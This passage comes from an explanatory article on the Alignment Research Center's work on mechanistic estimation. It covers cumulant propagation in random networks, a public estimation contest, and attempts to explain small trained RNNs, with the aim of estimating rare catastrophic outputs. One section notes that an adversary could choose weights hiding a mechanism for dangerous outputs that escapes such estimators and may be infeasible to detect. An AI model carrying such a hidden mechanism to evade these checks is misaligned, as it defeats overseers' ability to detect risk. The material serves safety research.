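Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. There is no reason for the 49 percent, but the explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator only has to check 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it counts those and assumes that half of the rest output 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The explanation stays short because the estimator calculates the part that has no pattern.

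This is also why ARC claims only to match sampling. In a case like this one, a mechanistic estimator can't do much better than sampling until it has enough time to check everything.

### Stopping the explanation from stating the answer

As the principle stands, the explanation can still be just the correct answer. In an example from *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, the explanation states that the average is 0.42, and the estimator only has to copy that number.

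ARC repairs this by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. For a language model, c might be the opening of a prompt and x the rest of it. The explanation has to be fixed before a context is drawn at random, and the estimator then has to give the average over x for that context.

A single number is no longer enough, because different contexts have different averages. The explanation could still list the average for every context, but with contexts of 100 bits the list would be too long, with about 10³⁰ entries, far more than any network has weights. The repair depends on there being so many contexts. If there were only 1,000, a large network's explanation would have room for the whole list.

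ARC requires the estimator to be accurate only on average over the contexts. ARC can't require accuracy in every context, because a context could be a complicated program that the network then runs. The explanation has to be written before anyone knows which program the network will run, so it can't describe that program's structure. The estimator may therefore be badly wrong in a few contexts, provided they are rare enough.

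### No definition of "mechanistic"

Sampling meets every requirement except that the estimator be mechanistic. It takes exactly the permitted time, has the permitted error and needs no explanation, so without that requirement the principle would be trivially true.

But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In 2025 it described mechanistic estimates as deductive and gave a rough test, which was that they avoid random sampling. By 2026 it had a better working rule, that a mechanistic estimate must never rely on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour. This applies to the network as a whole, to each of its parts, and to anything calculated from them. For instance, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not treat them as correlated in general. It may still use randomness to choose what to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about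 the rest.

The rule is clear enough to guide research, and people can probably agree on most cases. But nobody can prove or disprove the general principle while one of its conditions is undefined. Its status is therefore somewhat weaker than the no-coincidence conjecture's, which is at least precise.

ARC has results for particular cases. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove that a mechanistic method can match sampling for wide networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that roughly match sampling on several other random problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula. None of these methods uses an explanation, because random weights and formulas have no special structure to point out,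 so the results are not evidence about how long an explanation has to be when there is structure.

The principle is extremely bold if it applies to everything. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues point out that it would allow someone to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, only by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies. It would also have to hold for any computer program with a time limit, and an estimator that could handle all such programs would work for every network architecture.

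### Short descriptions that take too long to unpack

ARC's best guess in 2026 was that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the network. If an estimator is inaccurate on a network, the network must be unusual, and anything unusual about it makes a shorter description possible. ARC hopes that an estimator that works for typical random networks would also work for every network that can't be compressed. The explanation would then only have to supply the network's compressed form.

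An explanation can omit some details of the weights. A string of a million random bits has no exact description much shorter than itself, but "it's random" covers everything of interest about it. Similarly, an explanation could specify the kind of network and let the estimator treat the network as a typical example of that kind.

However, the shortest description may be useless in practice. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program can produce all its weights from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training. But recovering the weights this way means repeating the whole training run. Longer descriptions could take less time to unpack, so ARC suggests that the explanation might have to be a series of descriptions, each longer but faster to unpack than the one before.

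Heuristic explanations therefore trade off length against running time, much as proofs trade off length against tightness. It is still only a hope that some description is both short enough and fast enough. ARC wrote in 2026 that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### What the principle would and would not provide

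If the principle is true, an explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network and still be far shorter than a brute-force proof. Its size depends on the number of weights, so it would not grow with longer inputs.

The principle would not by itself solve the problem of rare outputs. Suppose an output has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the estimator may take as long as a million runs of the network. An estimator that always answers zero would satisfy the principle, because its squared error is 10⁻¹⁸ and the principle allows about 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator might need as much time as sampling does to be sure of getting close to the true probability. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, since they have a lot of structure to exploit. That improvement matters most for estimating the risk of catastrophe, but it is not part of the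 principle.

The principle also requires only that an explanation exists, not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time or check that it is accurate. For the random formulas with a secret solution, the secret assignment explains why a formula has a solution. With 100 variables, the assignment is only 100 bits long, but someone who doesn't already know it might never find it. ARC has a separate version of the principle in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training.

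## Experiments: estimation in networks with random weights

Presuming independence should work best when the weights really are random, as they are in every network before training, because any structure it misses is then there only by chance. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) showed that for wide random networks, a mechanistic estimate can be much more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

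The networks are plain MLPs with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Every weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and every input is a list of n numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate each output's average over all inputs. Most earlier theory of wide networks fixes the input and averages over the possible weights. Here that average would be zero by symmetry, so it gives no information about the specific network the estimator receives.

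Running the network once takes about n² operations per layer, and the outputs have variance around 1. Sampling therefore needs time proportional to n²/ε² for an expected squared error of ε².

### Carrying cumulants through a layer

Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, a method that ARC introduced in 2022, to work out how the activations in each layer vary across inputs. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and don't run any inputs through the network.

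Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. A covariance measures how much two neurons rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a single neuron's distribution is, as well as relations between two or three neurons that covariances miss. A joint cumulant is zero if the neurons are independent, so leaving it out is a way of presuming independence.

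Each neuron's input is a sum of n small contributions with random weights, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is close to a bell curve, for which every cumulant above the second order is zero. The wider the network, the closer the distribution is to a bell curve and the less the higher-order cumulants matter.

Multiplying by a weight matrix W is simple. It turns the list of means μ into Wμ and the table of covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ, both exactly. ReLU is harder. Suppose two neurons receive inputs that follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 1/16. This is a typical size for the first layer of a network 256 neurons wide. ReLU replaces the negative half of each curve with zeros, which gives each neuron

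mean = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399
variance = 1/2 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

The covariance c between the two inputs becomes an infinite sum that starts with

c/4 + c²/(4π) + …

The second-order version of the estimator keeps only the term c/4, where the factor of ¼ is ½ × ½ because each ReLU lets a change through half of the time. For c = 1/16 this gives 0.0156, while the true covariance is 0.0159, so the estimate is 2 percent too low. The error shrinks in wider networks, because typical correlations are around 1/√n and the largest omitted term depends on their square.

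The same shortcut would underestimate the variances by 27 percent, however wide the network is. A variance is a neuron's covariance with itself, so c is 1 and the shortcut gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. In the next layer, the estimated standard deviations of the neurons' inputs would be about 14 percent too small, and so would the estimated average output of a neuron whose input has mean 0.

Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, and do the same for higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. If the highest order they track is odd, they also track one number that summarises part of the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. So a careless presumption of independence can fail even when the weights are random. They had to analyse the errors mathematically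 to find which terms they could safely ignore.

### Accuracy and running time

The estimator tracks cumulants up to order K. For a fixed number of layers, its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, but there are about nᴷ cumulants of order K. The basic version of the algorithm takes around nᴷ⁺¹ operations per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of K, its running time matches the n²/ε² that sampling takes, up to a constant factor.

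A faster version stores the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller tables when K is at least 3. It gives the same answer in about 1/n of the time, again up to constant factors. With this version, the proven time is proportional to

n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

For a network 1,000 neurons wide, this would be a thousandfold reduction if the constants were equal. The theorem applies only if ε² is no larger than about 1/n², which is the accuracy that sampling reaches after n² runs. It also requires the depth to stay fixed as the width grows and the activation functions to be polynomials. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to it.

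The table shows how much computation each order takes for a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The operation counts come from the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' formulas for the factorised version, which is the same as the basic version for the first two orders.

| Highest order tracked | Distinct cumulants of that order per layer | Operations | Number of runs that cost the same |
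|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.1 million | 2 |
| 2 | 32,896 | 480 million | 730 |
| 3 | 2.8 million | 11 billion | 16,000 |
| 4 | 183 million | 2.1 trillion | 3.2 million |

With random weights, the estimator needs no advice, so nobody has to study the individual network. But greater accuracy still takes more computation, since each additional order multiplies the number of operations by 20 to 400.

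Worst-case bounds get looser as a network gets wider, but the estimates improve. The estimator relies on the assumption that errors mostly cancel, and they cancel more reliably when there are more of them.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using five random networks for each setting. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network.

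At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions had roughly a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, they were about 10 to 100 times better than sampling. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. A form of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Networks with tanh or GELU (a smoother alternative to ReLU) gave similar results.

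Estimates become less accurate with depth because each layer adds new errors to those from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this for deeper networks. If so, going from four to eight layers makes the fourth-order squared error 16 times larger. It also about quadruples the factorised algorithm's operations, while sampling's operations only double and its accuracy stays the same. Together, these effects would reduce the estimator's advantage over sampling by a factor of about 30. A wider network would restore the advantage, but in narrow, deep networks, tracking more orders can even make the estimate worse.

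These comparisons count arithmetic operations, which makes the estimator look better than it currently is. Measured by running time, it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than in the operation counts, and ARC acknowledges that it is often slower than sampling. Most of the running time is spent on a small fraction of the operations, which run inefficiently in Python. The counts also leave out repeated calculations that a better program would avoid. Wu and colleagues expect that more programming work would fix both problems, which seems likely, but they haven't done it.

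### Rare outputs

To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers before the threshold, and tracked cumulants up to the third order. Tracking them took about as many operations as running the network 5,695 times.

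With that many runs, sampling becomes worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The estimator's typical error stayed below 30 percent of the true probability down to about 1.8 in a million, a hundredth of that threshold. By the usual formula, sampling would need around six million runs to be as accurate at that probability, roughly a thousand times as many. The estimator remained more accurate than the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than the threshold. At still smaller probabilities, no method did much better than answering zero.

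The third-order cumulants make this possible. A simpler method would fit a bell curve to each neuron's input and calculate how much of the curve lies above the threshold, but small departures from a bell curve matter a lot in the tails. For example, a value drawn from a bell curve is more than three standard deviations above the mean about 0.135 percent of the time. If the distribution has the same mean and variance but a slight skew of 0.1, a standard correction raises this to about 0.19 percent, an increase of over 40 percent.

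Wu and colleagues also measured the mean, variance and skew from samples and calculated the tail from them. This was more accurate than fitting a bell curve, but less accurate than deriving the cumulants from the weights. So the estimator's advantage comes partly from a better formula for the tail and partly from more accurate inputs to that formula.

This is the most encouraging result for ARC's purposes, since ARC wants to estimate outputs that sampling would miss. However, the outputs in this experiment are rare because many small random contributions happen to add up, and a method based on bell curves should handle that kind of rarity well. A failure that depends on a specific combination of conditions could have a very different distribution.

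Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with 36 sampled inputs per step. This may be because sampling errors tend to average out over many steps, while the estimator's errors can accumulate. Another possible reason is that the estimator's accuracy guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights.

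### Deeper networks in a public contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states that these methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC launched the contest in June 2026 to find better methods, and contestants could use any approach, including sampling. The networks in the first main phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep.

The best methods in that phase were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, gives some of the reasons. One participant found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory at 16 layers on a machine with 61.5 gigabytes.

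Contestants also found that errors from different layers partly cancel, so correcting only some of them could make the final estimate worse, as the first correction to the twin prime estimate did. The published entries may not be representative, because the leaders in this phase had not explained their methods when the survey appeared.

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The contestant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* (September 2026) that a third-order method scored about 200 times better than sampling on these networks. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, with any fraction below a tenth counted as a tenth. This is good evidence that cumulant propagation can work at a moderate depth if the network is wide enough, though AIcrowd chose the width and depth to make it more competitive.

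It took a lot of work to make the method fit the operation limit. ARC's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the operations allowed. Each layer creates new third-order cumulants, which the estimator has to carry through all the later layers. This took 95 percent of the operations in 504aldo's final version. Leaving out the contribution of even one earlier layer at the end made the error about four times larger. 504aldo listed 25 ideas that hadn't worked. The AI model Claude wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction.

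One shortcut halved the error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo approximated part of the fourth-order information by multiplying the covariances by a single number for each layer, instead of tracking it. These numbers came from measurements on eight networks, and 504aldo could not explain why the relation holds. The shortcut therefore partly extrapolates from observed networks, which mechanistic estimates are supposed to avoid.

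All this effort went into designing an algorithm for a whole family of networks. Once it exists, anyone can apply it to a new random network of the same dimensions without further research. Finding an explanation therefore still takes effort, but only once for the family instead of once for each network.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC has had similar success with random problems that don't involve a full network. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems in which the quantity of interest is the average of a product of k factors. All the factors depend on the same random x, but each also has its own randomly chosen settings. There are three main examples:

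- **Half-spaces.** Draw k random planes through the origin and choose one side of each. The aim is to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of all of them. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a single ReLU layer are active at once.
- **Random formulas.** Each factor is 1 if a random assignment satisfies a particular clause and 0 if it doesn't. The average of the product is the fraction of all assignments that solve the formula.
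- **Permanents.** Take a square table of random zeros and ones, and randomly pick one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column. The probability that every chosen entry is a one, multiplied by the number of possible picks, is the table's permanent.

Multiplying everything out exactly would take exponentially long. ARC's estimators multiply in one factor at a time and simplify the product before multiplying in the next. For half-spaces, ARC replaces the running product with the best-fitting low-degree polynomial. If x has n coordinates, the degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². With 100 coordinates and an accuracy equivalent to a million samples, the estimator uses polynomials of degree 3. As with cumulants, higher accuracy requires tracking many more numbers.

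ARC knows the distribution of the remaining factors, so it can work out how much each feature of the running product is likely to matter once those factors are included, and drop the least important features. This takes a different calculation for each problem, and so far it has worked mainly where the distributions are very symmetrical. In 2025, for example, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose random planes favour some directions over others.

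The methods roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and random formulas, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind sampling on permanents of matrices of zeros and ones. Permanents of matrices with entries 1 or −1 turned out to be trivial because the terms in the sum are uncorrelated.

An estimator can match sampling on random formulas without being able to tell whether a formula has a solution. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, sampling would almost certainly find no solutions, so an estimator that always answered zero would match it. These results are therefore compatible with the evidence that proving a random formula unsolvable is extremely hard.

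ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling, by a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) achieved this speed-up for several problems, including random formulas, but report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and a disproof of the general conjecture during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The weaker principle that mechanistic estimators can match sampling is still open.

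### Guarantees on average and certificates for one network

The theorems about random networks bound the squared error averaged over random draws of the weights. They don't certify the estimate for any particular network. If the average squared error is 10⁻⁶, at most one network in a hundred can have a squared error above 10⁻⁴, but the estimator doesn't identify which ones or give an error bar for each network.

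A compact proof certifies its bound for the particular network being studied. Sampling falls between compact proofs and cumulant propagation. Its estimate can be wrong by chance, but the chance comes from the inputs, which the tester draws, rather than from the weights. The tester can repeat the experiment with new inputs, and for common outputs the spread of the results shows how accurate the average is. Running cumulant propagation again on the same network gives the same answer.

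This matters most when someone else has chosen the weights. Random weights have a minuscule chance of matching those of a network with a hidden mechanism for producing dangerous outputs. The theorem allows the estimator to be completely wrong about such a network, because such a network contributes almost nothing to the average. If a developer or an adversary picks those weights on purpose, the low probability of drawing them at random is no longer reassuring. Checking whether the weights look random might not help either, because some kinds of hidden structure are probably infeasible to detect.

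A mechanistic estimator can have a guarantee that holds in the worst case, not just on average. One of the speed-ups that Hilton and colleagues report has such a guarantee, and it doesn't assume that anything about the problem is random. It applies to the covariance of the output of several linear operators applied in sequence, so it doesn't cover networks with non-linear steps such as ReLU.

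## Experiments: estimation in trained networks

A network with random weights should find the second-largest of ten numbers about 10 percent of the time. One trained network with 432 weights finds it 95.3 percent of the time. An estimator that treats the weights as random would give far too low an accuracy for this network, so it needs an explanation of the structure that training produced in the weights.

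The network comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that ARC released in January 2026 as test cases for anyone who hopes to explain neural networks completely. The largest has only 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one number at a time and store what they need in a set of hidden neurons. After reading a number x, the network replaces the stored values h with

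ReLU(Wh + ux),

where W and u are weights that stay the same at every step. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the stored values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The numbers are random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
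| 2 | 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | far more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

### Two numbers

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The mechanism is easiest to see in a version that ARC built by hand, which never makes a mistake. For a list a, b, the network's first neuron ends at b − a and its second at a − b, except that ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. For the list 0.5, 2, the neurons end at 1.5 and 0. The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, and the second position's score is the reverse, so the network picks the first position, which scores 1.5 while the second scores −1.5.

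The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights are less tidy. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so the gap between its two scores is pa − qb for some fixed positive p and q. The possible inputs fall into six regions, each with its own p and q. In four of them, it is enough to check which of p and q is larger. The other two lie along the line a = b, where a and b are hardest to tell apart. There p and q need to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

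The error rate then follows from geometry. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the share of mistakes is the share of a circle between the line a = b and the line where the network actually switches its answer:

1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a few operations to compute it, whereas sampling needed tens of thousands of runs.

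The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W has magnitude above or below 1, accounts for 14 bits. Finding which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions adds 4. The two near-equalities add 11 each, because a match that close would have about a 1 in 2¹¹ probability of occurring by chance. The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks training plausibly did about 40 bits of optimisation, because it probably had to make p and q match, and so considers this network fully understood.

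This explanation doesn't depend on giving up proof. It goes through every region, and calculating p and q more precisely would give the exact error rate, apart from rounding.

### Three numbers

Each additional number puts the stored values through another ReLU, so the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC considers a full case-by-case explanation inadequate even for lists of three. It used approximate symmetries instead, where the network does nearly the same thing in several regions. An estimator can analyse one of these regions and reuse the result for the others, which saves operations and bits of surprise.

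Giving up proof helps here because an estimator can treat regions that are only approximately alike as identical, which introduces a small error, whereas a proof would have to bound the differences between them.

ARC produced two estimates, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. An estimate for a single network could be accurate by luck, so ARC also added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over the noisy copies. On this test, estimation was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. The analysis was at least good enough for ARC to build an improved network by hand, with 99.99 percent accuracy.

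So the large advantage over sampling at 10 weights had disappeared at 32, even though ARC understood both networks fairly well.

### Ten numbers

In the 432-weight network, each of the 16 neurons can be active or inactive at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most can never occur, but far too many remain to check one by one.

The surprise would also be far too large. Training can't have done more optimisation than it takes to specify the weights, which is 13,824 bits for 432 weights at 32 bits each. An explanation that used one bit per region would exceed this limit at about 14,000 regions. An explanation that goes through the cases separately becomes too long whether it ends in a guaranteed bound or a best guess.

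ARC therefore looked for neurons with a recognisable function. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far. Their sum always equals that number, or zero if every number has been negative. At each step, the first neuron's value becomes the previous sum, and the second's becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For a list that starts 0.5, 2, 1, the first neuron's values are 0, 0.5 and 2, and the second's are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.

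A third neuron holds how far the newest number is below this maximum. Two more do the same but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

ARC extended this idea to build a network that tracks all ten maxima obtained by leaving out one number at a time. It is 99 percent accurate, better than the trained network. But it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be doing exactly the same thing. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections to the rest, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network.

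The descriptions of the five recognised neurons are also approximate. The errors are larger for the more complicated neurons, and ARC did not work out how much they matter. The estimate can't leave them out, because an explanation based on idealised neurons would predict an accuracy close to 100 percent, which is nearly 5 points too high. An estimate from twenty random runs typically has about the same error.

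Assuming the errors are independent might not work well either, because an RNN uses the same weights at every step. Suppose the weight that carries the maximum forward were 1.02 instead of 1. The first number in the list would be multiplied by this weight nine times and end up about 20 percent too large. If each step instead had its own random error of about 2 percent, the errors would partly cancel, and the total error would typically be about 6 percent.

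A proof would need a bound on these errors, which could easily be as loose as the bounds on the leftover attention matrices in the small transformer. An estimator needs only their typical effect, which should be easier to find. But it can't calculate even that for the 11 neurons nobody has described, because it isn't clear what they approximate. Giving up proof makes the errors in a description easier to deal with, but it doesn't remove the need to find a description.

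ARC has publicly challenged anyone to produce an estimate for this network that matches sampling, and would consider success a major research breakthrough. Sampling is hard to match because a thousand runs, at about 2,900 multiplications each, take only about three million multiplications and give the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 points. The estimation method also has to work on average over noisy copies of the network or, better, over networks trained from different random starting points.

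Responding to ARC's challenge in the comments on its post, Martin Keane found that the network makes no mistakes when every number except the largest two is zero. The pattern of active neurons is also quite stable after a large number arrives. Once the pattern is known, the remaining steps are linear and can be multiplied together into a single matrix, much like the tables for the small transformer. This could avoid checking many cases separately. However, if the network never fails on the largest two numbers alone, the other eight must cause its failures. Keane's calculation leaves them out, so it can't yet explain why the accuracy is 95.3 percent and not 100.

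Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, thought that Keane was getting close, but said that an estimate would have to deduce correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In a later comment, Hilton called the progress "fairly marginal" and recalled no specific effort on these networks in the previous six months apart from the comments. No solution seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Because so few people have tried, the lack of a solution is weaker evidence that the problem is hard than it would be for a famous open problem, although ARC's own researchers had put substantial effort into it.

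Training is also only part of the difficulty. ARC expects even random RNNs to be much harder to estimate than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights lets interesting structure arise by chance. Cumulant propagation would also help little with only 16 neurons, since it relies on networks being wide. A network with more weights can still be easier to estimate. The transformer that picks the largest number has about twenty times as many, yet Wu's estimate of its accuracy was off by only 0.002 points, because its single attention step is much easier to analyse than ten rounds of ReLU.

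ARC sees its analysis of these networks mainly as a warm-up. Researchers did most of it by hand, whereas ARC ultimately wants an algorithm to find the structure, whether or not people can understand it. The failure on 432 weights is therefore not a direct test of ARC's plan. It does show that ARC is far from its goal, because language models, which it also wants to explain, can easily do the same task. *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anyone can measure how often it solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict this from its weights.

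### A trained layer on top of a random one

ARC has also studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the incoming weights stay random and training changes only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into a single output. The estimator should work for any choice of these output weights, including the worst possible one.

Low-order cumulants work well if the output weights are random, but training can select combinations of neurons that behave quite differently from random ones. Suppose the network learns to multiply two of its inputs, x₁ and x₂. The product has mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, like a standard Gaussian, so an estimator that stops at third-order cumulants can't distinguish the two. But the product's fourth-order cumulant is 6 rather than the Gaussian's 0.

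If this product goes through a ReLU, the average output is 0.318, whereas the estimator would predict 0.399, which is 25 percent too high. The error is far worse for rare outputs. The product exceeds 5 on about one input in a thousand. Under a bell curve, it would do so only about once in 3.5 million. Tracking fourth-order cumulants would help in this example, but for other output weights the largest cumulants may be of even higher order. ARC therefore doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work here.

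ARC's solution is to give the estimator advice about what the trained layer computes. The layer's output, before any final non-linear step, is close to a polynomial in the inputs. The advice lists the polynomial's coefficients in a form suited to normally distributed inputs, with one table for each degree. The degree-2 table has an entry for every pair of inputs and the degree-3 table has one for every triple, so with 100 inputs they have 10,000 and a million entries respectively. ARC allows the advice to be about as long as the list of trained weights, so both tables would fit if the hidden layer had a few million neurons.

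The estimator then has to turn the tables into cumulants. This is easy if the polynomial has only degree-2 terms. If A is the table, the fourth-order cumulant is 48 times the sum of the diagonal entries of A⁴. For the product x₁x₂, the only non-zero entries of A are two halves, one for the pair (1, 2) and one for (2, 1). A⁴ then has two diagonal entries of 1/16, which gives

48 × 2/16 = 6.

In general, though, each cumulant is an infinite sum over ways of combining the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC needs a faster way to calculate the terms and identify which ones it can ignore. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on this but no full solution. In 2026 it acknowledged that it did not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure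 into advice, which suggests that the problem was still open.

This advice is a fairly complete description of the function the trained layer computes. The estimator still depends on knowing the structure, but nobody has to recognise that structure by eye, as ARC did with the running maximum. ARC believes that an algorithm could learn the tables while the network trains. If so, finding an explanation for each network would take computation but no new research.

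A solution might still be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. ARC also sees some reason to expect the opposite, since a method designed for the worst possible output weights might do better on ordinary ones. Either way, it would cover only a narrow case, because ordinary training changes every layer and the layers are usually not so much wider than the input.

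### Training on an estimate

Ordinary training uses sampled inputs, so it may miss a rare but disastrous one. ARC hopes to train on a mechanistic estimate, which could account for such an input without sampling it.

When Wu and colleagues used this method to train a small network to imitate a random one (distillation), the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. But cumulant propagation can be inaccurate in such a narrow network even before training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to learned structure.

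Some evidence suggests that estimates can remain useful during training. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fischer and others, who trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by tracking only means and covariances. They tracked these separately for each class of input, such as each digit, which gives the estimator some of the structure in the data.

For networks in general, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random part. Cumulant propagation could then presume independence only for the random part. They expect that identifying the structured part will require access to the training process, because it may not be identifiable from the final weights alone.

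The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar idea, in which advice specifies which higher-order cumulants the estimator should track, and an algorithm updates this advice after every training step. The advice might be a compressed description of the weights, but ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network could start by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and then use the scrambled values. The estimator might then need a description of the scrambled values, which a description of the original weights might not provide.

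Even testing such methods fairly is harder for trained networks than for random ones. Hilton gave this as a reason ARC's public contest used random weights. If contestants knew how the networks were trained, they could train many similar ones in advance and fit a statistical model that predicts the average output from the weights. A mechanistic method would have difficulty beating it on typical networks. But the statistical model's predictions would depend on each new network resembling the earlier ones, so it could miss a rare failure that none of them had.

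## Arguments: the cost of finding and trusting an explanation

An explanation that is quick to run is little help if it takes years to find, or if nobody can tell whether to believe it. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into explaining a network with 432 weights and still could not do it. If every network needed that much study, giving up proof would only move the work from checking explanations to finding them.

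### Building the explanation during training

ARC proposes that an algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains. It states this as a version of its matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". Training starts from a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the choice of training data at each step. ARC conjectures that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which receives the same seed and takes at most a constant times as long. The explanation must let the estimator match sampling on average over seeds. Because the explaining algorithm has the seed, it can follow every training step and record structure as it forms in the weights.

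If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture allows explaining to take longer than training by any constant factor. An algorithm that took a thousand times as long as training would satisfy the conjecture, but no company could afford to run it on its largest models.

Someone would also have to invent the explaining algorithm. This might need to be done only once for each training method, just as cumulant propagation works for any wide random network. So far ARC has only partial ideas. For example, it is unsure whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find a compressed description of the network during training.

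The algorithm would also have to be in use from the start of training. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plans, thinks the plan could fail if a company only fine-tunes a model it trained years earlier. He thinks ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. A company with complete records could perhaps repeat the original training run, but that would take as much computation as it did the first time.

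All of this assumes an explanation exists. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures on the list. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments. Matolcsi gives a possible counterexample from outside number theory. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every n divisible by four, there is an n by n table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all orthogonal to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple reason for it. ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason. One conjecture isn't strong evidence against ARC's view, but it shows how hard it can be to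 find an explanation even for a one-line statement.

### Why the finished weights may not be enough

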